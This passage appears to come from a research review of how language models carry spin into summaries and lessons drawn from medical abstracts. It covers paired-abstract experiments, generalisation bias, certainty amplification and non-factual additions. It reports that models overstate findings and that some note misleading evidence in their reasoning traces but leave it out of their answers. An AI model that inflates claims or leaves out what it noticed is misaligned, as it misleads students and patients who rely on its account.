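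Results varied widely between models. With the detect-first prompt, the gap was 0.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but still 3.60 for Med42 70B, a biomedical model. Five models fell below the human experts' 0.71. Two of these had negative gaps, meaning they now rated the treatments lower when the abstract contained spin. One of them, AlpaCare 7B, went from 6.05 to −1.29, which looks more like overcorrection than improved judgement.

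The gap can also shrink because the model has become harsher in general. In the colposcopy example, the detect-first prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun version from 7 to 4, as intended, but it also lowered the rating of the neutral version from 3 to 2, although that version had no spin to discount. Supplying the correct labels gave ratings of 6 and 2, so the gap stayed at 4 points.

Yun and colleagues didn't test the instruction to be sceptical on its own, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from that instruction and how much from checking for spin. Newer work on a related problem suggests that warnings help only partly. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added misleading statements to medical questions and then warned three models that the added text might be false. For the more harmful type of statement, models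 were misled 10 to 14 percentage points less often with the warning, but still 28.5% to 57.4% of the time. The warning may also reduce accuracy on questions that contain nothing misleading, which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 85.3% of the time without it and 81.5% with it.

The biggest limitation for lessons is that Yun and colleagues tested their remedies only on ratings. Asking a model to check for spin before it writes a summary or study guide is a sensible precaution, but this experiment doesn't show that it works.

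### Weaker effects outside cancer

Thirty trials from one field are a small sample, so Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Human auditors had already found spin in all of them. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions that the human editors had used for the cancer abstracts, so the pairs are semi-synthetic.

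| | 30 cancer pairs | 150 semi-synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection accuracy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Best detection accuracy | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Benefit gap, ordinary prompt | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Benefit gap, correct labels | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Benefit gap, model's own labels | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Summary gap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 2.47 | 0.80 |
| Summary gap, GPT-4o Mini as judge | 3.59 | 1.69 |
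| Summary gap, OpenBioLLM 70B as judge | 4.32 | 1.70 |

The effects were in the same direction but much smaller. The models' own labels no longer helped, and the detect-first prompt reduced the gap less than it had for the cancer trials.

Yun and colleagues think the gaps shrank because a model, GPT-4o, wrote the neutral versions. If it left some spin in them, the two abstracts in each pair would be more alike. A model that detected the remaining spin would also be marked wrong on detection, because the neutral versions are labeled as having none. The gaps probably also shrank because GPT-4o seems to have had only the abstracts, so it couldn't restore results that the authors had left out. The human editors could, as they did with the death rates in the breast-cancer trial. The semi-synthetic gap may therefore be closer to the effect of wording and emphasis alone, while the cancer gap also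 includes the effect of missing results. No human experts rated the new pairs, so the comparison with people is based only on the 30 cancer trials.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the paired experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The gap of 3.38 comes from systems that are now at least two years old, and today's models could do much better. Several recent studies test related abilities, with mixed results.

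Current models are very good at working out whether a trial succeeded. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, gave 250 cancer-trial abstracts to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked whether each trial had met its primary outcome. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time. When Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the result, the models followed the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases. Lesson-makers want models to follow the text this closely, but it also means that a model will usually follow an abstract that clearly states a false result.

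Accuracy depends on how much of the abstract the model is given. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) had tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on the same 250 trials. It was right for 97% of trials when given the title and full abstract, and for 92% when given only the conclusion. o1 classified ten unsuccessful trials as successful from the conclusion but not from the whole abstract, and six of those ten conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. Pasting only a paper's conclusion into a lesson tool is therefore riskier than pasting the whole abstract.

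A model that knows a trial missed its primary outcome may still judge the treatment too favourably, and newer models do respond to confident wording when they make judgements. The closest thing to a paired experiment on 2026 models is *Style over Substance?* by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026). They used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a confident and a cautious style without changing the content, then asked six other models to review both versions. All six preferred the confident version overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored it higher for 36% and lower for 27%.

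The average differences were small, between 0.1 and 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, and seem to come more from models marking down caution than from rewarding confidence. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were unusually hesitant, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so normal scientific caution may lower scores much less. The models were also reviewing whole machine-learning papers, which are quite different from lessons about medical trials. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe a smaller experiment that tested something closer to spin. AI reviewers gave rejected papers higher ratings after researchers rewrote the abstracts to overclaim.

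The gap between recognising a problem and acting on it also appears in other forms. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added fabricated evidence or bare assertions to medical questions. Models mentioned the added material in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces, the working they write out before answering, but in only 7% to 90% of their answers. A student who sees only the finished lesson might not learn that the model had noticed something odd.

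Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, searched the internal activity of 22 open-weight models for information about how well the evidence supports a medical claim. A simple statistical classifier could recover some of this information, but the grades the models gave when asked were no better than chance. The internal signal was modest and depended largely on the claim's wording. A model that judges evidence by its wording would have little protection against spin, which often works through wording.

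The wording of a user's question can also affect the answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about fixed sets of trial abstracts. When the researchers asked the same positively worded question twice, the two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 72.0% when one question was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). The effect of wording was small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency, but it grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several messages. A student who asks why a treatment works, instead of whether it does, may therefore get a slightly more favourable lesson from the same abstract.

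## Comparisons of AI summaries with their sources

The paired experiments showed that models pass on spin, but not whether they make claims stronger. Testing that requires comparing each summary with its source. The largest such comparison, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), found that most models broadened the conclusions of medical abstracts. Its counting method probably overstates the effect.

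### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and three versions of Claude. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

Two coders checked the results reported in each text for three kinds of broad claim:

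- **Generics.** One abstract reported that patients given aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than patients given enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations.
- **Present-tense claims.** In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".
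- **Recommendations.** Another abstract said that its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it "a preferred dietary approach" for them.

The second example also turns an association into a cause, which is a more serious change than the tense.

A text counted as generalised if it had at least one such claim, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Agreement was good, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, but the paper doesn't describe the two main coders as blinded.

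### Results for ten models

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, the systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
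| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

With the simple prompt, nine of the ten models produced more generalised conclusions than the abstracts contained. Narrowing was rare. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened the conclusions of 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed those of three generalised ones.

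In the statistical analysis, six models differed significantly from the abstracts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend Claude for summarising research. The recommendation is reasonable for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it repeats the mistake researchers make when they treat a null trial's non-significant difference as no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 generalised summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, yet only the ChatGPT-4.5 result counted as significant (p = .047), and it missed the stricter threshold of .025 that Peters and Chin-Yee set for this analysis. Of the 24 Claude 3.7 Sonnet summaries that fell into a different category from their abstract, 22 were broader. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

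In the multidisciplinary journals, by contrast, the published totals imply that 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. After the four older models summarised them, the number was between 83 and 91 with the simple prompt and between 81 and 95 across all prompts, so there was no clear increase. The evidence of broadening comes from medical texts, the only texts the six newer models summarised.

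### How to read the odds ratios

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. For the medical abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 20 to 80, or 0.25. For the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote with the simple prompt, they were 65 to 35, or about 1.86. The odds ratio is 1.86 ÷ 0.25, or about 7.4.

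Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 65% of the summaries, so they were about three times as common in the summaries, even though their odds were more than seven times as high. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but the two diverge as the event becomes more common. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, the paper reports an adjusted odds ratio of 39 and describes the summaries as 39 times more likely to contain generalised conclusions. That is impossible because 20% of the abstracts already had them, and a fivefold increase would bring the share to 100%.

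The study's best-known result is also an odds ratio. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this in their abstract as "nearly five times more likely", and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* makes the claim in similar words. If, say, 40% of the expert summaries had generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, slightly less than twice the share.

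The figure also depends on which models the researchers included. Four of the six sets of AI summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from DeepSeek. The separate odds ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its programming interface, to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model, so it can't show how experts compare with the models that stayed closest to the abstracts.

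### Settings and instructions

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low setting. However, only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0, and most people who use chatbots through a website can't change the temperature.

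Contrary to its purpose, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Of the six models given this prompt, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one. They present this as speculation, and they tested only one wording. A simpler explanation is that asking a model to avoid inaccuracy doesn't specify that it should keep the past tense or name the patients studied. A model, like many people, could treat "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" as an accurate summary.

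### What the score measures

One objection to this study is that verb tense and generics are only proxies for overstatement. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a present-tense generic, and the evidence fully supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements are often justified and useful. They judged only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the evidence supported the claim.

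Their published counts strengthen the objection, because at least for the four older models, the headline score in effect measures verb tense. The paper breaks the changes down by type for these models, in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that went from restricted to generalised equals the number that went from past to present tense. This makes sense, since generics, as the study defines them, are always in the present tense, and recommendations usually are too.

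Part of the gap may be stylistic. Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, and a chatbot explaining a study to a general reader may drop that convention. Among other remedies, they propose that developers make models summarise studies in the past tense. This would improve the score almost automatically, but a sentence such as "treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" would pass even though the trial behind it was inconclusive.

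Changes to recommendations are more worrying in principle, since they could affect how doctors treat patients, but they were rare. Of the 800 summaries the older models wrote with the simple prompt, 19 added a recommendation and 30 omitted one.

The tense can still matter, because "the drug helped these patients" describes an event, while "the drug helps patients" can lead readers to apply the result to other people. However, *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and models interpret such sentences differently. Some of the published examples also contain errors that are not just differences in style, such as the causal claim about diabetes. The study is good evidence that many models made the conclusions of medical abstracts sound broader, but its percentages don't measure how often claims were false or unjustified.

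### Changes in certainty with newer models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more recent models make claims sound more certain when rewriting them. They had GPT-5.4 mini judge each pair of texts without telling it which was the original, then repeated each comparison with the order reversed.

This judgement is subjective. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the average human view somewhat better than individual people did (a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34), so it can be used to estimate averages but not to settle single cases.

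The test most like a lesson used 500 abstracts from five disciplines in the social and life sciences. Five models summarised, paraphrased or simplified them, and the judge matched the claims in each output with those in the abstract. The models made 11% to 23% of the matched claims sound more certain, and did this 3 to 11 times as often as they made claims sound less certain. This is the most direct evidence so far that models amplify claims from abstracts, and it covers fields outside medicine. Its main weakness is that nobody has checked the claim matching against human judgements, which Belem and colleagues acknowledge.

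The bias was less consistent when models rewrote single findings as news. Belem and colleagues gave the models 397 sentences from research papers and asked for versions suitable for *The New York Times*. The largest models they tested gave these results:

| Model | More certain | Less certain | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
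| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so not every current model amplifies findings on every task. Larger models did better in some families but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

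These results show that two earlier recommendations, setting the temperature to 0 and choosing Claude, don't reliably prevent distortion. Setting the temperature to 0 made the distortion worse, mostly by increasing certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21% of claims from the abstracts, the second-highest rate of the five models. This doesn't contradict the results of Peters and Chin-Yee, who tested different models and used a different measure.

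More specific instructions helped. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but the certainty of many individual claims still changed.

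Repeated rewriting can increase overstatement, which matters if someone turns an abstract into a study guide and then the guide into a quiz. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, however, most of the change happened in the first round.

Adding certainty is only one way to make a result look better. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries that three models wrote from clinical trial records and found that the summaries tended to present results favourably. This was a smaller problem than claims with no basis in the record.

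Nobody has established why models do this. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people whose ratings help train chatbots prefer confident, widely applicable answers. Belem and colleagues consider a similar explanation plausible. They also checked whether models strengthen the claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful relationship.

### Opposite verdicts on the same chatbot

Other comparisons assess the overall quality of AI summaries, with conflicting results. The press team of *Science* found ChatGPT unsuitable for the team's work, while a study of prostate cancer papers found that ChatGPT wrote better lay summaries than the researchers did.

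The SciPak team at *Science* writes short summaries of new papers for journalists. In a trial of about a year, it gave ChatGPT Plus two papers a week, roughly 64 in all, with three prompts for each. One asked for a general lay summary, one for a more precise but accessible version, and one for a summary that followed the team's own template. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, gave these details in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Average scores were between 2 and 3 out of 5. In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, Eisenstadt (2025) concluded that the chatbot "did not meet SciPak's standards".

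For a paper that had found a correlation between higher body weight in childhood and schizophrenia, ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". The headline particularly alarmed Eisenstadt, who told The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* that confusion between correlation and causation came up several times. An editor who hadn't read the paper couldn't easily notice the error.

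The raters were the staff members who had written the human versions, and they knew which text was which. Eisenstadt defends this choice, arguing that someone who has already covered a study will notice if a summary leaves out that it was done in mice. But writers have an interest in the outcome of a test of whether software can do their job, and Eisenstadt acknowledges that bias. The team also kept its prompts almost unchanged, apart from asking the chatbot to stop saying "groundbreaking", and used no reasoning models.

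Rinderknecht, Engelmann and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*. They gave ChatGPT the title, abstract and keywords of 204 papers from *Cancers*, a journal that requires authors to write a lay summary. One prompt followed the journal's instructions, and an extended version also asked for text that a sixth grader could read. Two urologists, both co-authors of the study, rated the summaries' accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

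A summary counted as high quality if both raters gave it at least 4, it passed a readability test, and it had 120 to 150 words. With the extended prompt, 79% of ChatGPT's summaries qualified, compared with 5% of the authors' own.

Accuracy explains little of that gap. Both raters scored 88% of the authors' summaries and 99% of ChatGPT's at 4 or higher for accuracy. The authors' summaries failed mainly because 69% were the wrong length and 77% were too hard to read. The extended prompt improved readability but made no significant difference to accuracy.

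The accuracy rating also favoured the chatbot, because the raters compared each summary with the abstract and keywords. A summary that copied the abstract's spin could get full marks, and an author who added a caution from the full paper could lose marks for departing from the abstract. Such cautions are probably common, since Thelwall found that claims outside the social sciences and humanities tended to be weaker in the discussion than in the abstract.

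The two trials also compared ChatGPT with different groups of writers, so both results can be true. ChatGPT did worse than professional science writers in one trial and better than researchers in the other. Rinderknecht and colleagues point out that researchers often have no training in writing for the public.

Even within one study, the verdict can depend on the criteria. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), headache specialists compared literature summaries by experts with those of three AI models. The scores differed only slightly, but in their written comments the specialists found important weaknesses in the AI summaries' clinical relevance and depth of interpretation.

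| Comparison | Human writers | Raters | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Medical experts | Two trained coders | Breadth of the claims | Experts did better |
| Eisenstadt | Press writers at *Science* | The same writers | Appeal and fitness for release to journalists | Writers did better |
| Rinderknecht and colleagues | The papers' authors | Two blinded urologists | Agreement with the abstract, readability and length | ChatGPT did better |
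| *Ten Headache Specialists* | Medical experts | Headache specialists | Scores and written comments | Similar scores, but critical comments on the AI summaries |

The task given to the model matters too. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models write one-sentence summaries of 35,621 biomedical abstracts, using researchers' summaries as examples. All five wrote summaries that were harder to read than the abstracts, whereas ChatGPT's summaries in the prostate cancer study were much easier to read than the authors' own. The five models also reused more of the abstracts' vocabulary than researchers did. Between 33% and 40% of the words in their summaries were new, compared with 46% for the researchers. Staying close to the source leaves less room to amplify spin, but makes existing spin more likely to carry over.

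None of these comparisons settles whether AI summaries are generally better than human ones. In a lesson, how broad and certain the claims are matters more than word count or fit with a press template, so the work of Peters and Chin-Yee and of Belem and colleagues is more relevant than the overall ratings.

### How often people exaggerate

People exaggerated research long before chatbots did. The standard study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories about the same research. When a news story contained an exaggeration, the press release often did too. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists therefore seems to begin at the universities.

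Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), who repeated the study under almost the same title, describe three kinds of exaggeration: in the advice given to readers, in causal claims, and in conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. These criteria are a better measure of real overstatement than verb tense. The schizophrenia headline would count as exaggeration under them, but changing "the drug was effective" to "the drug is effective" would not by itself.

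*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlational studies overstated the case for a causal link in 2014 (interval 16% to 45%), compared with 13% in 2015 (interval 6% to 25%), after the study by Sumner and colleagues had received wide publicity. The samples were small, and the drop may have had other causes.

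The university press release about Peters and Chin-Yee's own study is an example of this. It begins by stating that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, with the accuracy prompt, and the coders classified those conclusions as broader than the source, not as inaccurate.

The press-release figures of 28% and 13% count causal overstatements, while the 65% for ChatGPT-4o counts texts with any generic, present-tense claim or recommendation, including those whose source already had one. These figures therefore don't show that chatbots exaggerate more than press officers. In a closer comparison by Belem and colleagues, their judge found that human-written news stories changed the certainty of 24% of findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the five main models' news versions of the same findings. This comparison wasn't controlled,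 because journalists had their own aims and may have known more about the research.

The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* set an unusually demanding standard because they are specialists writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press offices have stronger reasons to hype results. A student without an AI lesson might read a press release or a news story, and no study has coded all of these alongside AI summaries of the same papers.

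### Correct numbers and overbroad claims

Current models may be much better at copying numbers than at keeping claims within the evidence. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, November 2026) reports an audit of five machine-learning papers that AI systems had written from experimental results or notes. These were new research papers, not summaries, so the audit is only indirect evidence about lessons. Two people checked 618 numbers and found one that was wrong. They also checked 179 sentences that made claims and agreed that five went beyond the evidence.

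Sentences that claim more than a study tested are easy to miss. Two AI systems each wrote a paper about a study that had tested only one linear model, logistic regression. One paper's abstract began with a claim about "linear classifiers", and the other paper referred to "simple classifiers", an even wider group. A reader who checked every figure in either paper would find nothing wrong with these sentences.

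The first paper came from a system with 30 specialised AI agents, one of which audited claims against a list of what the data supported. This auditor had approved the sentence about linear classifiers because the list contained a valid claim about logistic regression. Nguyen and Bagci then had the auditor also list what the study had not tested. The new version caught four of the five overbroad claims instead of three, and wrongly flagged 21 acceptable sentences instead of 24, out of 173. They designed the change after seeing the errors, so it still needs a test on new papers.

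Someone checking a lesson could use this idea by listing the patients, treatments and outcomes that a study did not cover, then looking for sentences in the lesson that include them. An abstract often has enough detail for a partial list, as the breast-cancer abstract does.

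## Expert checks of what models add when they explain or expand

The comparisons of summaries with their sources mostly covered claims already in the abstract. A lesson also contains material that the abstract lacks, and long formats such as podcasts need the most. The model can draw this material from its training, find it in other documents, or invent it, and the finished lesson rarely shows which.

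The breast-cancer abstract illustrates how much is missing. These are parts that a lesson on a trial usually needs:

| Part of the lesson | Does the abstract supply it? |
|---|---|
| Sample | Yes: 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed despite hormone treatment |
| Procedure | Partly: random assignment to one of two drugs, and the outcomes compared |
| Harms | Barely: a remark that both drugs "were well tolerated" |
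| Mechanism | No |
| Limitations | No, although the confidence interval shows how uncertain the main result is |
| Quiz answers | Partly: the figures settle what the trial found, but the wrong options and their explanations have to come from elsewhere |

A lesson on a cancer drug needs to cover side effects, so when the abstract doesn't report them, a model may invent a figure, like the 3% in the earlier example.

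### Why an addition is not an error in itself

Good teachers and editors add information too. *Elaborative Simplification* (Srikanth and Li, 2020) studied news articles that professional editors had rewritten for schoolchildren. One article mentions that scientists can sometimes tell whether a mummy's arteries had hardened. The children's version explains that an artery "is a tube that moves blood through the body", and that it could show whether the person had been healthy. Neither sentence is in the original, and a child would struggle without them.

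Srikanth and Li compared 1,042 articles with the versions for the youngest readers and confirmed 1,299 elaborations. The true number is higher, because annotators checked only 4,178 of the 6,207 candidate sentences a program had picked out. They also rated how closely each elaboration depended on its article. About a third (406) were general, like the definition of an artery, and would fit many articles. The largest group (470) was highly specific, typically interpretations of the story's events or conclusions drawn from them.

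Specific elaborations are often the most helpful, but in a lesson about research they are also the riskiest. One article describes a girl who attends two schools each year. The simplified version adds that switching between schools "makes it more difficult to learn", a causal claim that the matching passage of the original doesn't make. Most readers would accept it as common sense. A model that adds a similar explanation of why a drug worked, or what a trial means for patients, may be making a claim that nobody has tested.

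Someone therefore has to judge each addition against what is known about the subject, which usually takes an expert.

Rosati (2023), in *Background Knowledge Grounding for Readable, Relevant, and Factual Biomedical Lay Summaries*, tested whether supplying background from reference works improves summaries written by models that are now old. The added passages came from Wikipedia, its simple-English edition, a database of medical terms and other abstracts. They made the summaries slightly more readable but didn't improve their factuality scores, and GPT-3.5 scored highest on factuality without them. However, the scoring compared each summary only with the original paper, so a correct definition taken from Wikipedia could lower its score. Rosati acknowledges this problem, which leaves open whether the reference works made the additions more accurate.

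### Additions in 345 summaries

In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each summarise 115 abstracts of randomised trials in plain language. Two fifth-year medical students rated how accurately each of the 345 summaries described the patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and results. They also highlighted anything the model had added and judged whether it was factual, giving their reasons.

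Some additions were the kind a beginner needs. GPT-4 explained whiplash as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard", and Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth".

One abstract compared injections of morphine and a steroid for knee arthritis. GPT-4 reported the conclusion, then added that if "granny or grandpa" had arthritis pain, a morphine injection could help them better. The student who assessed this called the information "technically true" but marked the sentence as non-factual because it was bad advice. Another abstract said that a study "aimed to determine if" the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". That sentence presents a research question as a finding and doesn't mention rats.

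| | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual additions | 53 | 57 | 8 |
| Summaries with at least one | 36 (31.3%) | 44 (38.3%) | 8 (7.0%) |
| Reading level compared with the abstract | 2.9 school grades easier | 2.9 grades easier | 0.6 grades harder |

The results table in *FACTPICO* defines GPT-4's 31.3% as the share of summaries with at least one non-factual addition, and the arithmetic supports this, since 36 of 115 summaries is 31.3%. The paper's text describes the figure as a share of all additions, which makes it easy to misquote. Joseph and colleagues don't report how many additions GPT-4 made in total, so their results don't show how often an addition was wrong.

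Alpaca made the fewest bad additions because it mostly copied the abstract, and its summaries were no easier to read. The two models that did simplify the text also added false or misleading material. These additions weren't needed to fill space, since GPT-4's summaries averaged 163 tokens, less than half the length of the abstracts.

Some errors came from leaving out information. In one trial, participants received either general advice on healthy eating or personalised advice, which for some included the result of a genetic test related to heart health. GPT-4 left out the general advice, described the trial as a test of whether people who know they carry a risk gene eat better, and concluded that knowing "didn't make people eat healthier". A reader of this summary can't tell what the trial compared, and a teacher who expanded it into a lesson would be explaining a different experiment.

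The students agreed well on whether an addition was correct (kappa 0.86, for the 48 additions that both had marked), but less well on which sentences contained additions (0.65). Additions may be hard to recognise, especially when the model has reworded everything around them.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the students' ratings. On single summaries, four established measures had correlations of 0.22 to 0.41 with the students' average ratings, and the best method, which used GPT-4, reached 0.63. Joseph and colleagues didn't test any of these scores on the additions, because checking those requires sources outside the abstract.

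All three models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable, so the percentages are best read as a record of how those older models performed. The kinds of error are more likely to persist, because a model that explains a trial to a beginner still has to decide what the result means for someone like them.

### A more favourable result from sentence-by-sentence rewriting

Experts in another project found that models could match people. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in 2023 and 2024 in which teams built systems to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. In the first year, science writers rated versions of 40 abstracts without knowing which ones people had written. The best system, based on a version of GPT-3.5, scored 96.6 out of 100 for faithfulness to the abstract,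 while human experts averaged 96.3. It also replaced and explained technical terms slightly more accurately than they did (96.9 versus 95.8).

This seems to conflict with *FACTPICO*, but the tasks were different. The contest required systems to rewrite each abstract sentence by sentence, with every sentence corresponding to one in the source. Systems could therefore add a definition but not a paragraph of advice, and readers could check any line against the original. A podcast script doesn't limit additions in this way, and its lines don't have to correspond to sentences in the source.

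Even so, Ondov and colleagues saw "large, convincing hallucinations" in some outputs. They didn't search for these systematically, so their frequency is unknown. They warn that rare errors may be especially harmful in a system that is usually right, because users learn to trust it.

The second year's results show the same tension between accuracy and simplicity that Joseph and colleagues found. Experts judged 19 sets of rewrites of 400 abstracts. The most accurate set scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity. The best set overall, made with GPT-4o, scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity.

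### How small error rates add up

The two projects also counted differently. Ondov and colleagues averaged scores over sentences, while Joseph and colleagues counted summaries with at least one bad addition, so a rate that is low by the first measure can be high by the second.

If a lesson contains 20 additions, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same calculation applies to a trial with 20 outcomes. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rate of additions in lessons made from abstracts.

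| Chance that each addition is wrong | 5 additions | 20 additions | 50 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

The more a model adds, the more likely the text is to contain an error. A model that is wrong about 1% of its additions will make at least one error in one out of 20 short summaries, but in more than a third of lessons with 50 additions. For a lesson with 20 additions to have only a 5% risk of error, the model could be wrong only about once in 390 additions.

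The weakest assumption is that errors occur independently. A model that misunderstands a trial may get several things wrong at once, which would concentrate errors in some lessons and leave others with none. The counts in *FACTPICO* allow a rough check. If GPT-4's 53 bad additions had been spread at random among its 115 summaries, about 43 summaries would have contained at least one, but only 36 did. For Llama-2, the expected number is 45 and the actual number is 44. Errors may have clustered a little in GPT-4's summaries, but the assumption isn't far off for these short texts. It could be less accurate for long lessons, because later sections build on earlier ones.

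The calculation also gives every error equal weight. A slightly wrong definition of an artery matters less than a false statement about side effects, but the 64% figure doesn't indicate which kind a student will encounter.

### Podcasts made from whole documents

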